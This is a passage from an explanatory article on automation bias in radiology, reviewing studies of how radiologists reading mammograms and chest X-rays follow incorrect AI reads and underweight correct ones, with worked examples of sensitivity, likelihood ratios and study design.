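# Why radiologists follow wrong AI reads and underuse correct ones

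## What does a radiologist have to weigh when an AI read is on the screen?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, such as X-rays. Software has helped them for about 30 years. Older programs searched for features that engineers had defined by hand, such as the size or texture of a lump. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, explains that current AI systems learn from large sets of images which patterns go with disease. The radiologist usually makes the decision, and has to weigh the AI read, meaning whatever output the system gives for the image, against their own judgement. An unaided read is a judgement made without seeing the AI's output.

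### Two kinds of picture

A screening mammogram is an X-ray examination of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. It normally consists of two images of each breast, and the reader decides whether to recall her for further tests or wait until the next screening round. The British programme invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years, and two trained readers examine each mammogram, according to Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

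Nearly all women who attend breast screening are healthy. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) analysed 306,839 screening examinations from three British centres. Pairs of human readers had recalled 4.4% of the women and found about eight cancers per 1,000. Fewer than one in five of the recalled women had cancer.

Many radiologists grade mammograms on the American College of Radiology's BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) scale. The college's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) ties each grade to a likelihood of cancer and a next step. Categories 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) call for routine screening. Category 3, "probably benign", covers likelihoods up to 2% and calls for closer follow-up, typically after six months. Category 4, "suspicious", starts above 2% and calls for a tissue sample.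 The form splits it into 4A, 4B and 4C at 10% and 50%. Category 5 starts at 95%.

A treating doctor usually orders a chest X-ray to answer a question, perhaps about a symptom, and the radiologist looks for any of several conditions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the film that could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, the opacity is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, blood, and therefore cancer, becomes more likely. An AI system that works only from images has no information about the cough.

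In their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to rate how likely each possible condition was, using a slider from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely", and then to say whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up for it.

### What the AI puts on the screen

Some AI reads give the radiologist much more information than others. The system that Oberije and colleagues tested gives only a recommendation to recall or not recall, based on the whole examination. Others label an image normal or abnormal, or propose a BI-RADS category. The chest X-ray system that Agarwal and colleagues used in their experiment lists a probability for each condition. Some systems draw a box around the suspicious area, with or without a score, so the reader can at least check whether the AI has marked something real.

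When radiologists see the AI read also varies. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists graded each mammogram without seeing the AI's risk score. The radiologists could then look at the AI's results at a meeting about the cases that either of them had put in BI-RADS 4 or 5 and those the AI had scored 10. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers saw the AI's marked regions only when their colleagues had decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman. In both designs, people saw the AI read after someone had formed an unaided opinion, whereas in other designs it is on the screen from the start.

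### Keeping score

Suppose an AI system reads 100 X-rays, and 20 of the patients have the disease. The numbers are invented.

| | Disease present (20) | Disease absent (80) |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flags the case** | 16 | 8 |
| **AI does not flag the case** | 4 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader calls negative, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The AI's errors are the four false negatives, where it misses disease, and the eight false positives, where it flags a healthy patient.

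Most systems first produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a case is flagged. With a lower cut-off, the AI would catch more of the 20 diseased cases but raise more false alarms among the 80 healthy ones. To compare systems without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

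If a radiologist flags 20 of the same 100 cases, including 15 that the AI also flagged, the two disagree on 14 cases, nine flagged only by the AI and five only by the radiologist. In breast screening, such disagreements go to arbitration or consensus, where a third reader, a panel or the original two readers decide whether to recall the woman. Some centres also arbitrate cases where both readers wanted a recall.

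Screening programmes used second readers and arbitration long before AI, because two readers find more cancer than one. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put sensitivity at 75% for a single reader and 83% for two readers with arbitration or consensus, based on three film-era studies. But recalling every woman whom either reader flags would bring in many healthy women. Warren and colleagues measured the effect of arbitration using past mammograms from 45,602 women. When a flag from either human reader counted as a recall, specificity was 91.3% and sensitivity 55.7%. Arbitration raised specificity to 96.5%, sparing more healthy women a recall, but it lowered sensitivity to 48.0% because some cancers that a reader had flagged were dismissed.

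Much of the gap between a sensitivity of 48% and the guideline's 83% comes from the diagnostic standard, the reference answer against which researchers score a read. Warren and colleagues followed the women for 39 months and counted as positive any cancer that appeared between screening rounds or at the next one, including many that no human reader had caught at the time. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues asked five specialist chest radiologists for a probability on each X-ray and counted the condition as present if the average exceeded 50%. A "wrong" AI read in that experiment is one that disagrees with expert opinion, while in mammography it is usually one that a biopsy or later follow-up contradicts.

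### Combining two pieces of evidence

Probability theory has a rule for how much new evidence should change someone's estimate of a probability, and the rule is simplest to state in odds. The odds of disease are the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In the table, 20 patients have the disease and 80 do not, so the odds are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at an image.

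A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if disease is present than if it is absent. The AI flags 80% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. This matches the table, where 16 of the 24 flagged patients have the disease. In breast screening, if eight women in 1,000 have cancer, a flag with the same likelihood ratio raises the probability only to about 6%.

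When two pieces of evidence are independent, the radiologist multiplies the odds once for each. For example, a patient's odds of pneumonia might be 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a patch on the film that is four times as common with pneumonia as without it, which brings the odds to 1 to 1. A blood test then gives a result that is three times as common with pneumonia as without it, which brings the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Researchers often work with the logarithm of the odds, called log-odds, because they can then add the effect of each piece of evidence instead of multiplying.

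The second multiplication is correct only if the blood result and the patch are unrelated once we know whether the patient has pneumonia. An AI read of the same film doesn't meet that condition, because the radiologist and the AI are looking at the same patch. An old scar that resembles pneumonia may well mislead both, and their agreement is then one mistake counted twice. In the extreme case, an AI that flagged every film on which this radiologist saw such a patch, whether the patient was sick or healthy, would add no information, and the odds should stay at 1 to 1 however good the AI's record looked on its own.

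Real systems fall somewhere between that extreme and the blood test. Radiologists need to know, among films that look to them like the current one, how much more often the AI flags sick patients than healthy ones, but the screen doesn't show that number. A radiologist who treats the AI's read as independent of their own makes the error that Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect.

The radiologist still has to turn the resulting probability into a yes or a no, and that decision depends on how harmful each mistake would be. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a needless follow-up should act once the odds pass 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. So a radiologist can sensibly order more tests for a patient who is probably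 fine, and two radiologists who agree on the probability of disease can make different decisions.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

"Calibration" means agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In this field, it can apply to a radiologist's confidence in themselves or to their trust in the AI. If radiologists are right nine times in ten when they say they are 90% sure, their self-confidence is well calibrated. The system in the table gets 88 of 100 cases right, so a radiologist who expects it to be right about 88% of the time has well-calibrated trust in it.

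Knowing that an AI is right in 88 of 100 reads doesn't tell a radiologist which 12 are wrong. A radiologist who accepted all 100 would accept every one of the AI's errors. One who followed 80 of the 88 correct reads and only three of the 12 wrong ones would show discriminating reliance, which means following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. This takes some ability to judge the image independently, and probably a fair idea of when one's own judgment is unreliable.

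Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, uses "calibrated reliance" to mean something closer to a working habit, in which the doctor forms a view before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as a conceptual framework, not as an estimate of how many radiologists work this way.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

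The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring of a flight. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors. People commit an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it or despite other evidence against it.

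In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 undergraduates did a simulated flight task with 100 events that required a response. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, and the students using it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students followed 3.92 of these on average, even though they knew that their gauges were always accurate and the aid was not. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84 for the other group.

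The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% when it was 94%. Undergraduates using a joystick are very different from radiologists, but the result is still relevant because the students followed the aid when it was wrong despite underrating it.

The concept later moved into medicine with clinical decision support, software that offers doctors diagnoses or recommendations. There, automation bias means the tendency to favour an automated suggestion, and Brady and colleagues keep the distinction between omission and commission errors. A radiologist makes an omission error by passing over a tumour because the AI did not flag it, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false-positive AI read that the image contradicts.

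Economists use the term "automation bias" more narrowly. Agarwal and colleagues apply it only when a radiologist gives the AI's evidence more weight than their own, and they call the opposite case automation neglect. A radiologist who leans only slightly towards "healthy" may give the AI half the weight of their own read and still be swayed to the wrong answer by a false alarm. By the economic definition that is neglect, but a doctor reviewing the case could easily call it automation bias.

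The term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people predict real outcomes, such as how well business students had done, and then choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would decide their bonus. People who had watched the model at work were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after the same mistake. Radiologists use the term more loosely. Brady and colleagues apply it to rejecting information solely because an AI produced it, whether or not the person has seen the AI make mistakes.

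Brady and colleagues warn that relying too much or too little on AI makes the combined result less accurate, and they cite evidence of both errors. In a mammography experiment, even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong BI-RADS category. In another study, radiologists and other physicians rated the same information about a chest X-ray as less reliable when it seemed to come from an AI than from a human expert. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the 227 radiologists they studied gave AI predictions too little weight. Wrong AI reads did considerable harm in the mammography experiment, which is surprising if radiologists discount what the AI tells them.

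## What happens to mammogram readers when the AI is wrong?

Concern about how software errors affect mammogram readers began with an older technology, computer-aided detection (CAD). A CAD program marked places on a mammogram that might contain cancer and left the reader to judge each mark. One such program, R2 ImageChecker, put about two marks on the average case, and many were false alarms. In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without its marks. The marks made no significant difference to the readers' average sensitivity or specificity.

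An average can hide harm on the few cases where the program fails, and the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore put together 60 new cases in which the program failed much more often. Thirty of the women had cancer. The program had marked 10 of these cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11 and left 9 with no mark at all. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the CAD output and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers wondered whether the cases were too hard, so they asked 19 other readers to judge them without CAD.

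| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer, marked correctly (10)** | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11)** | 53% | 66% |
| **Cancer, no mark (9)** | 21% | 46% |
| **Healthy, marked (12)** | 92% | 87% |
| **Healthy, no mark (18)** | 94% | 88% |

The gap between readers with and without CAD was widest on the nine cancers that CAD didn't mark. Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. Six senior readers looked at them again, knowing where they were, and the researchers excluded six cancers as undetectable based on their answers. Readers with CAD recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, while readers without it recalled 54%.

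Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign different readers to the two groups at random. The readers with CAD also recalled slightly fewer of the correctly marked cancers and slightly fewer healthy women. Part of the gap may therefore exist because these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone to begin with.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could have misled readers. They may have searched less carefully once they saw that the program had marked nothing, or they may have noticed the tumour, felt unsure about it and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

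Both reactions were understandable, given what the readers knew. They had learned a rule that worked fairly well in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases. The new set contained nine unmarked cancers and 18 unmarked healthy cases, and the readers kept using the rule even though it no longer worked well. Nobody had told them about the change, and four of the ten who later returned a questionnaire thought that CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before.

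### Wrong BI-RADS categories

CAD marked locations for the reader to assess, but an AI system that proposes a BI-RADS category offers an assessment of its own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that assessment is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that were presented as an AI system's but that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, the radiologists believed they were using a newly developed product, and the first ten cases were meant to make it seem credible.

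| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI suggested the wrong category for 12 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists categorized two or three of these correctly on average, and very experienced radiologists five or six. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high.

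Every radiologist saw a suggestion on every mammogram, so the experiment has no unaided reads to show how much the correct suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right on their own, the correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have got only 40% right, the correct suggestions raised it by 40 points and the wrong ones lowered it by 20. The 60-point gap in the table is the sum of the two effects, and it would be wider still if the 12 mislabelled mammograms happened to be harder than the others.

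The scoring also counts only the exact category as correct. A radiologist who chooses category 3 for a category 2 mammogram brings a healthy woman back after six months, which is a nuisance but not a missed cancer. Choosing 5 when the answer is 4 changes little, since both call for a tissue sample. Choosing 3 when the answer is 4 could delay a diagnosis. All of these errors count equally in the table's percentages.

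Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that nothing depended on the answers. Both points are fair, but the error rate matters less than it seems, because the right-hand column covers only cases where the suggestion was wrong. A system that erred less often would produce fewer such cases without necessarily making radiologists better at reading them. Frequent errors might even have made the radiologists more cautious, although the run of ten correct suggestions probably had the opposite effect. Staff at a hospital with a good system will see a much longer run than that.

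Two similar experiments help fill in the missing baseline. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, recruited 92 radiologists, more than half of whom read fewer than ten mammograms a week. The radiologists graded each breast separately on 15 mammograms and had to press a button to see the supposed AI's suggestions. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. On cases where they didn't press the button, they were right 61% of the time.

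If 61% is a reasonable stand-in for unaided accuracy, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 33. These differences are uncertain because the radiologists chose when to look, and may have skipped the suggestion on cases that were easier or harder than the rest. Overall, they got 64% of cases right, while the suggestions were right 73% of the time, so they would have scored better by accepting every suggestion. They answered incorrectly in most cases where the suggestion was wrong, and departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

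In the other experiment, radiologists sometimes gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with a real AI system, and the researchers secretly moved 30% of its categories up or down by one. When the radiologists saw the altered category first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they answered first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

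The second figure is clearer evidence of harm, because the radiologist had given the right answer before seeing the AI's advice. It comes from only six people at one hospital, reading a set in which half the cases were malignant. Still, the figure makes it hard to attribute Dratsch and colleagues' results to difficult mammograms alone. Whether the radiologists gave the AI more weight than their own judgement is a separate question.

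### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues; full paper in *Radiology*, July 2026) used real mistakes made by a commercial AI system from Lunit, whereas Dratsch and colleagues invented their AI's mistakes. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with the AI's marks on the screen.

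The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women. The researchers used biopsy results or three years of follow-up to determine who had cancer.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI. The same people read the same images both times, so neither harder cases nor different readers can explain the drop.

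In the second round, readers recalled fewer of the 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This result is harder to explain, because readers who simply did what the AI suggested should have recalled more of these women. So the claim that readers follow wrong AI is too broad. In this experiment, readers found fewer cancers when the AI didn't mark them, but its false marks didn't lead to more false alarms.

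Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the paper, took this as a sign that experienced readers judge false marks well. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, similarly concluded that they are about as sceptical of marked findings as they should be. A specificity of 39% is weak evidence for that, since the readers still recalled about six in ten of these healthy women.

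What counts as "wrong" here is also open to question. The system scores each suspicious region from 0 to 100, and Taib and colleagues displayed a mark for any score of 10 or more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of the healthy cases, on which the AI put two marks scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall this woman when they read alone, but only two did with the AI.

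The experiment counted this as a false alarm by the AI, but a score of 35 out of 100 may well have reassured a reader who was already worried about the image. If so, the four readers who changed their minds reached the right answer by following the AI. It matters a good deal how many of the other 13 cases were like this, because a mark with a score of 95 would test something quite different.

Readers can be sceptical of an AI's false alarms, but a false alarm can still sway them when it comes as a definite answer. Half of the wrong suggestions that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave their radiologists were too high, and one of the two largest human errors came where the supposed AI had put a breast two categories above the correct one. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers who were given a wrong first opinion had about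 twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when that opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person. The AI in that experiment had lower specificity than the human first readers, so many of its mistakes were presumably false alarms.

### A general reluctance to recall

Taib's readers recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer healthy women, perhaps because the AI made them less willing to recall anyone.

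Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, found such a change with an AI system from the same company. They used mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom had cancer. Two of three radiologists read each examination, and two discussed any that either reader had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI counted an examination as positive if it scored at least 40, a cut-off chosen to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist.

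| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Original screening radiologists** | 61% | 98% |
| **Study radiologists without AI** | 81% | 67% |
| **Study radiologists with AI** | 75% | 86% |
| **AI alone** | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists recalled 57% of the women, whereas the original radiologists had recalled 31% from the same mammograms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in the set, which nobody had told them, and lowered their threshold for recall. When they could see the AI's results, they recalled 44%, which was closer to the original rate. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

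Readers withdrew a flag from an examination 168 times and added one only six times. About two-thirds of the 168 women whose flags were withdrawn were healthy. The readers mostly dropped findings they had put in category 3, "probably benign", and kept nearly all of those in categories 4 and 5.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that are usually both called automation bias. Readers may drift towards the AI's general willingness to recall, which makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. Or they may copy the AI's particular errors, which makes both kinds more common. They argue that the drift could be useful if a screening programme sets the AI's cut-off carefully, but that copying errors only does harm.

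Taib's results look like a mixture of two effects. The median reader's odds of recalling a cancer that the AI missed fell from 71:29 to 39:61, a factor of about 3.8. The odds of recalling a healthy woman whom the AI wrongly marked fell from 79:21 to 61:39, a factor of about 2.4. A general reluctance to recall would lower both odds by a similar factor. The extra fall for the missed cancers would be expected if readers also took the lack of a mark as evidence of health. With ten readers and 28 cases, though, the difference between the two factors could easily be chance.

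The readers in both experiments always worked without AI first. Anything else that made them more cautious the second time, such as feeling that they had recalled too many women the first time, would look like an effect of the AI. Having half of the readers start with the AI could have ruled this out.

The results also depend on the mix of cases in the test sets. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer and radiologists already recall very few, so an AI can do little to reduce recalls further. The gain in specificity that Taib and colleagues measured would probably be smaller. Some of the loss in sensitivity might shrink too, but any part that comes from trusting the AI when it flags nothing would remain, and might grow if months of good performance led readers to trust it more.

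### Where the readers looked

Alberdi and colleagues couldn't tell whether their readers had overlooked the unmarked tumours or had seen and dismissed them. Eye tracking offers a way to find out because it records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

When Taib's readers looked at cancers that the AI had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. The researchers interpret this as reduced search effort that left tumours undetected. The difference is statistically significant, but it is only about one fixation in a 30-second reading. That seems too small to explain why readers using AI missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without it. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

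Fixations were also slightly shorter with AI in one group of cases, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. Accounts of the experiment disagree about which group it was. AuntMinnie assigns the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, while Taib's own abstract assigns them to the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked. The abstract is almost certainly right, because Hall quotes the *Radiology* paper as describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of false-positive marks. (Hall's article gives the durations as 54 and 56 seconds, which must be a slip.)

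The readers spent slightly less time on each glance in the cases where their specificity improved. This fits the idea that they dismissed low-scoring marks quickly rather than examining each one closely before rejecting it. When the AI was right, their fixations didn't change measurably, but only six of the 60 cases were healthy women whom the AI had correctly left unmarked, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a change there.

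Gommers, Verboom and colleagues also tracked readers' eyes in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), but they set out to measure the overall effect of AI support, not that of its mistakes. Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without an approved commercial system.

With AI, the radiologists ranked cancers above healthy cases more accurately, raising their mean AUC from 0.93 to 0.97. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant. Reading time stayed at about 30 seconds. The radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area versus 11.1% without AI) and looked at the tumour for longer (5.4 seconds versus 4.4).

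Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is reasonable when the AI has marked the right place. But the same habit could lead readers to miss a tumour the AI hasn't marked, because they pay less attention to the rest of the breast. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers themselves raised the possibility of automation bias.

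Whether readers find more cancers overall depends on how often the AI misses one. Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers the AI misses, as they did in Taib's study. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, readers must gain about 4 points on the cancers it marks to break even. If it misses one in five, they must gain 8 points. In Taib's test set, where the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, they would need to gain 17. An AI can therefore improve readers' average results while making them worse at finding the cancers it misses.

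## Does the same happen with chest X-rays?

Wrong AI reads also mislead radiologists on chest X-rays, where they have led to more false alarms and more missed cancers. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists at Rhode Island Hospital read the same 90 films in four sessions, at least a month apart. For each film, they said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT, a more detailed scan, to check for a possible lung growth.

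Half of the patients had lung cancer confirmed by biopsy. For the other half, a CT within two weeks of the X-ray showed no growths. Biopsy and CT are a firmer diagnostic standard than the expert opinion that Agarwal and colleagues had to use.

In the first session the radiologists worked without AI. In the other three they saw the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of each image, and an experimenter read the result aloud over a video call. They thought they were trying out a different AI program each time, but there was no AI. One of the researchers had chosen the labels, which were the same in all three sessions, and deliberately made 12 of them wrong. Four patients with cancer were labeled "Normal" and eight healthy patients were labeled "Abnormal". This gave the labels a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 82%, close to what real systems achieve.

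In one of the three sessions, the radiologists heard that the AI's results would not be saved, and in the other two they heard that the results would be. A box outlined the suspicious area on every film labelled "Abnormal", but only in the last session.

| Session | Cancers missed when the label was "Normal" (4 films) | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was "Abnormal" (8 films) |
|---|---|---|
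| **No AI** | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| **Result kept, no box** | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| **Result deleted, no box** | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| **Result kept, box** | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Five of the six increases over the session without AI were statistically significant. The exception was the rise in false alarms when there was a box (p = 0.052), although the paper's abstract reports it as significant.

The four cancers were easy to see, since the radiologists almost never missed them on their own. Bernstein and colleagues had picked films that radiologists would probably get right, to show that a label could change their minds. The eight healthy films were harder. Even without AI, the radiologists wanted a CT for about half of these patients, perhaps because they had heard that all the patients were older smokers and that the set contained more disease than usual.

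False alarms rose here but fell in Taib's mammography experiment, perhaps because readers can take reassurance from a mark with a low score but not from the word "Abnormal".

The session without AI always came first, so something other than the labels might have changed the radiologists' later decisions. But a general shift towards or away from ordering CTs wouldn't have made both kinds of error more common on the 12 films with wrong labels and less common on the other 78. That pattern is hard to explain unless the radiologists were following the labels.

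The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists from the analysis because this person suspected that the experiment was really about radiologists' behaviour and hadn't noticed whether results were kept or deleted. With five readers and four films, each session produced only 20 readings of the mislabelled cancers, so a miss rate of 33% means six or seven misses. The 95% confidence interval is 21.5% to 46.9% for that miss rate and 19.4% to 82.3% for the false alarm rate without AI.

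### Records and boxes

The radiologists raised fewer false alarms when they believed the AI's result would be deleted than when they believed it would be kept (80.5% vs. 86.0%, p = 0.03). They also missed fewer of the mislabelled cancers, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists worry about being sued. If the AI's result is on file, a patient's lawyer can obtain it, and a radiologist who overruled an "Abnormal" label and missed a cancer would have to explain why, so agreeing with the AI is safer. This would explain the extra false alarms, because an unnecessary CT carries much less legal risk than a missed tumour. It explains the missed cancers less well, since a radiologist can order a CT despite a "Normal" label at little legal risk. Yet keeping the AI's result on file raised both errors by about the same amount,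 6.3 percentage points for misses and 5.5 for false alarms.

The evidence for any effect of record-keeping is thin. A difference of 5.5 points is about two of the 40 readings of healthy films in each session. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody in an experiment can be sued. But the radiologists believed a senior colleague would compare their performance with their peers', so they may have worried about their reputations instead.

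The radiologists missed 20.7% of the mislabelled cancers in the session with boxes, compared with 33.0% in the session without them (p = 0.04). This difference is strange because these films were labelled "Normal", so they had no box and looked the same in both sessions.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the other films and left them more attention for these. That is possible, but the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the films for the fourth time. The researchers chose this order so that the radiologists wouldn't learn where the tumours were from the boxes before doing the other sessions. Sessions were almost four months apart on average, so the radiologists probably didn't remember much, but the improvement was only two or three readings out of 20, and a little practice could account for it.

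The box made no significant difference to false alarms on the eight healthy films (p = 0.19), even though a box should be most useful when it is wrong and the reader can see that there is nothing inside it. The box did help the radiologists find more of the cancers that were correctly labeled "Abnormal".

### A wrong diagnosis from an AI or a colleague

Bernstein's labels concerned a single question, but an AI read can also name a diagnosis. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested diagnostic advice on 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor reviewed eight cases online, each with a short patient history, an X-ray, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggested diagnoses were right, and the two wrong ones came with plausible findings to support them.

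Human experts prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson. For each doctor, they randomly chose two cases to come with a wrong diagnosis. The same film appeared with correct advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, so difficult films can't explain the results.

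Radiologists' accuracy was 40 percentage points higher when the advice was right than when it was wrong, and the gap for the other doctors was 38 points. The two groups look alike on this measure, but a doctor counted as correct for either accepting a right diagnosis or rejecting a wrong one. The gap would therefore be 100 points for a doctor who accepted everything and zero for one who could always tell good advice from bad.

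The acceptance rates are more informative. About 28% of the radiologists rejected both wrong diagnoses and another 28% accepted both, so the group accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. They accepted about 90% of the right ones. By the same calculation, the other doctors accepted 62% of the wrong diagnoses and 75% of the right ones. Whether a diagnosis was right therefore made much more difference to the radiologists' acceptance than to the other doctors'. The scoring is generous, because it counted doctors as correct even if they replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

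Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". Two cases are too few to sort people this way. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, a quarter would reject both and a quarter would accept both, which is close to what happened. No personal characteristic the researchers measured, including years of practice, predicted who would be susceptible.

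Radiologists gave the advice lower ratings when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A wrong diagnosis from Dr Johnson did about as much harm as one from CHEST-AI. At least part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow suggestions. The gap between right and wrong advice was especially wide for two films with abnormalities in well-known blind spots, behind the heart or at the top of a lung. Doctors who had accepted another explanation may never have looked there.

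Like Dratsch's mammography experiment, this one had no unaided reads for comparison.

### Boxes and example images

In Bernstein's experiment, wrong labels raised error rates by 18 to 35 percentage points. Changing how the AI presents its answer has usually had a smaller effect, and has sometimes made doctors perform worse. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies that tested explanations of the AI's output. The explanations improved doctors' performance in five studies, worsened it in two and had no effect in six.

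A later experiment used Gaube's eight cases to compare two kinds of explanation. The participants were 220 American physicians. Three-quarters were residents, and 132 were radiologists. They looked at each X-ray first and then saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI and its stated confidence. Again, six diagnoses were right and two were wrong. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own.

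| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Box on the patient's film** | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| **Typical example of the disease** | 85.3% | 26.1% |

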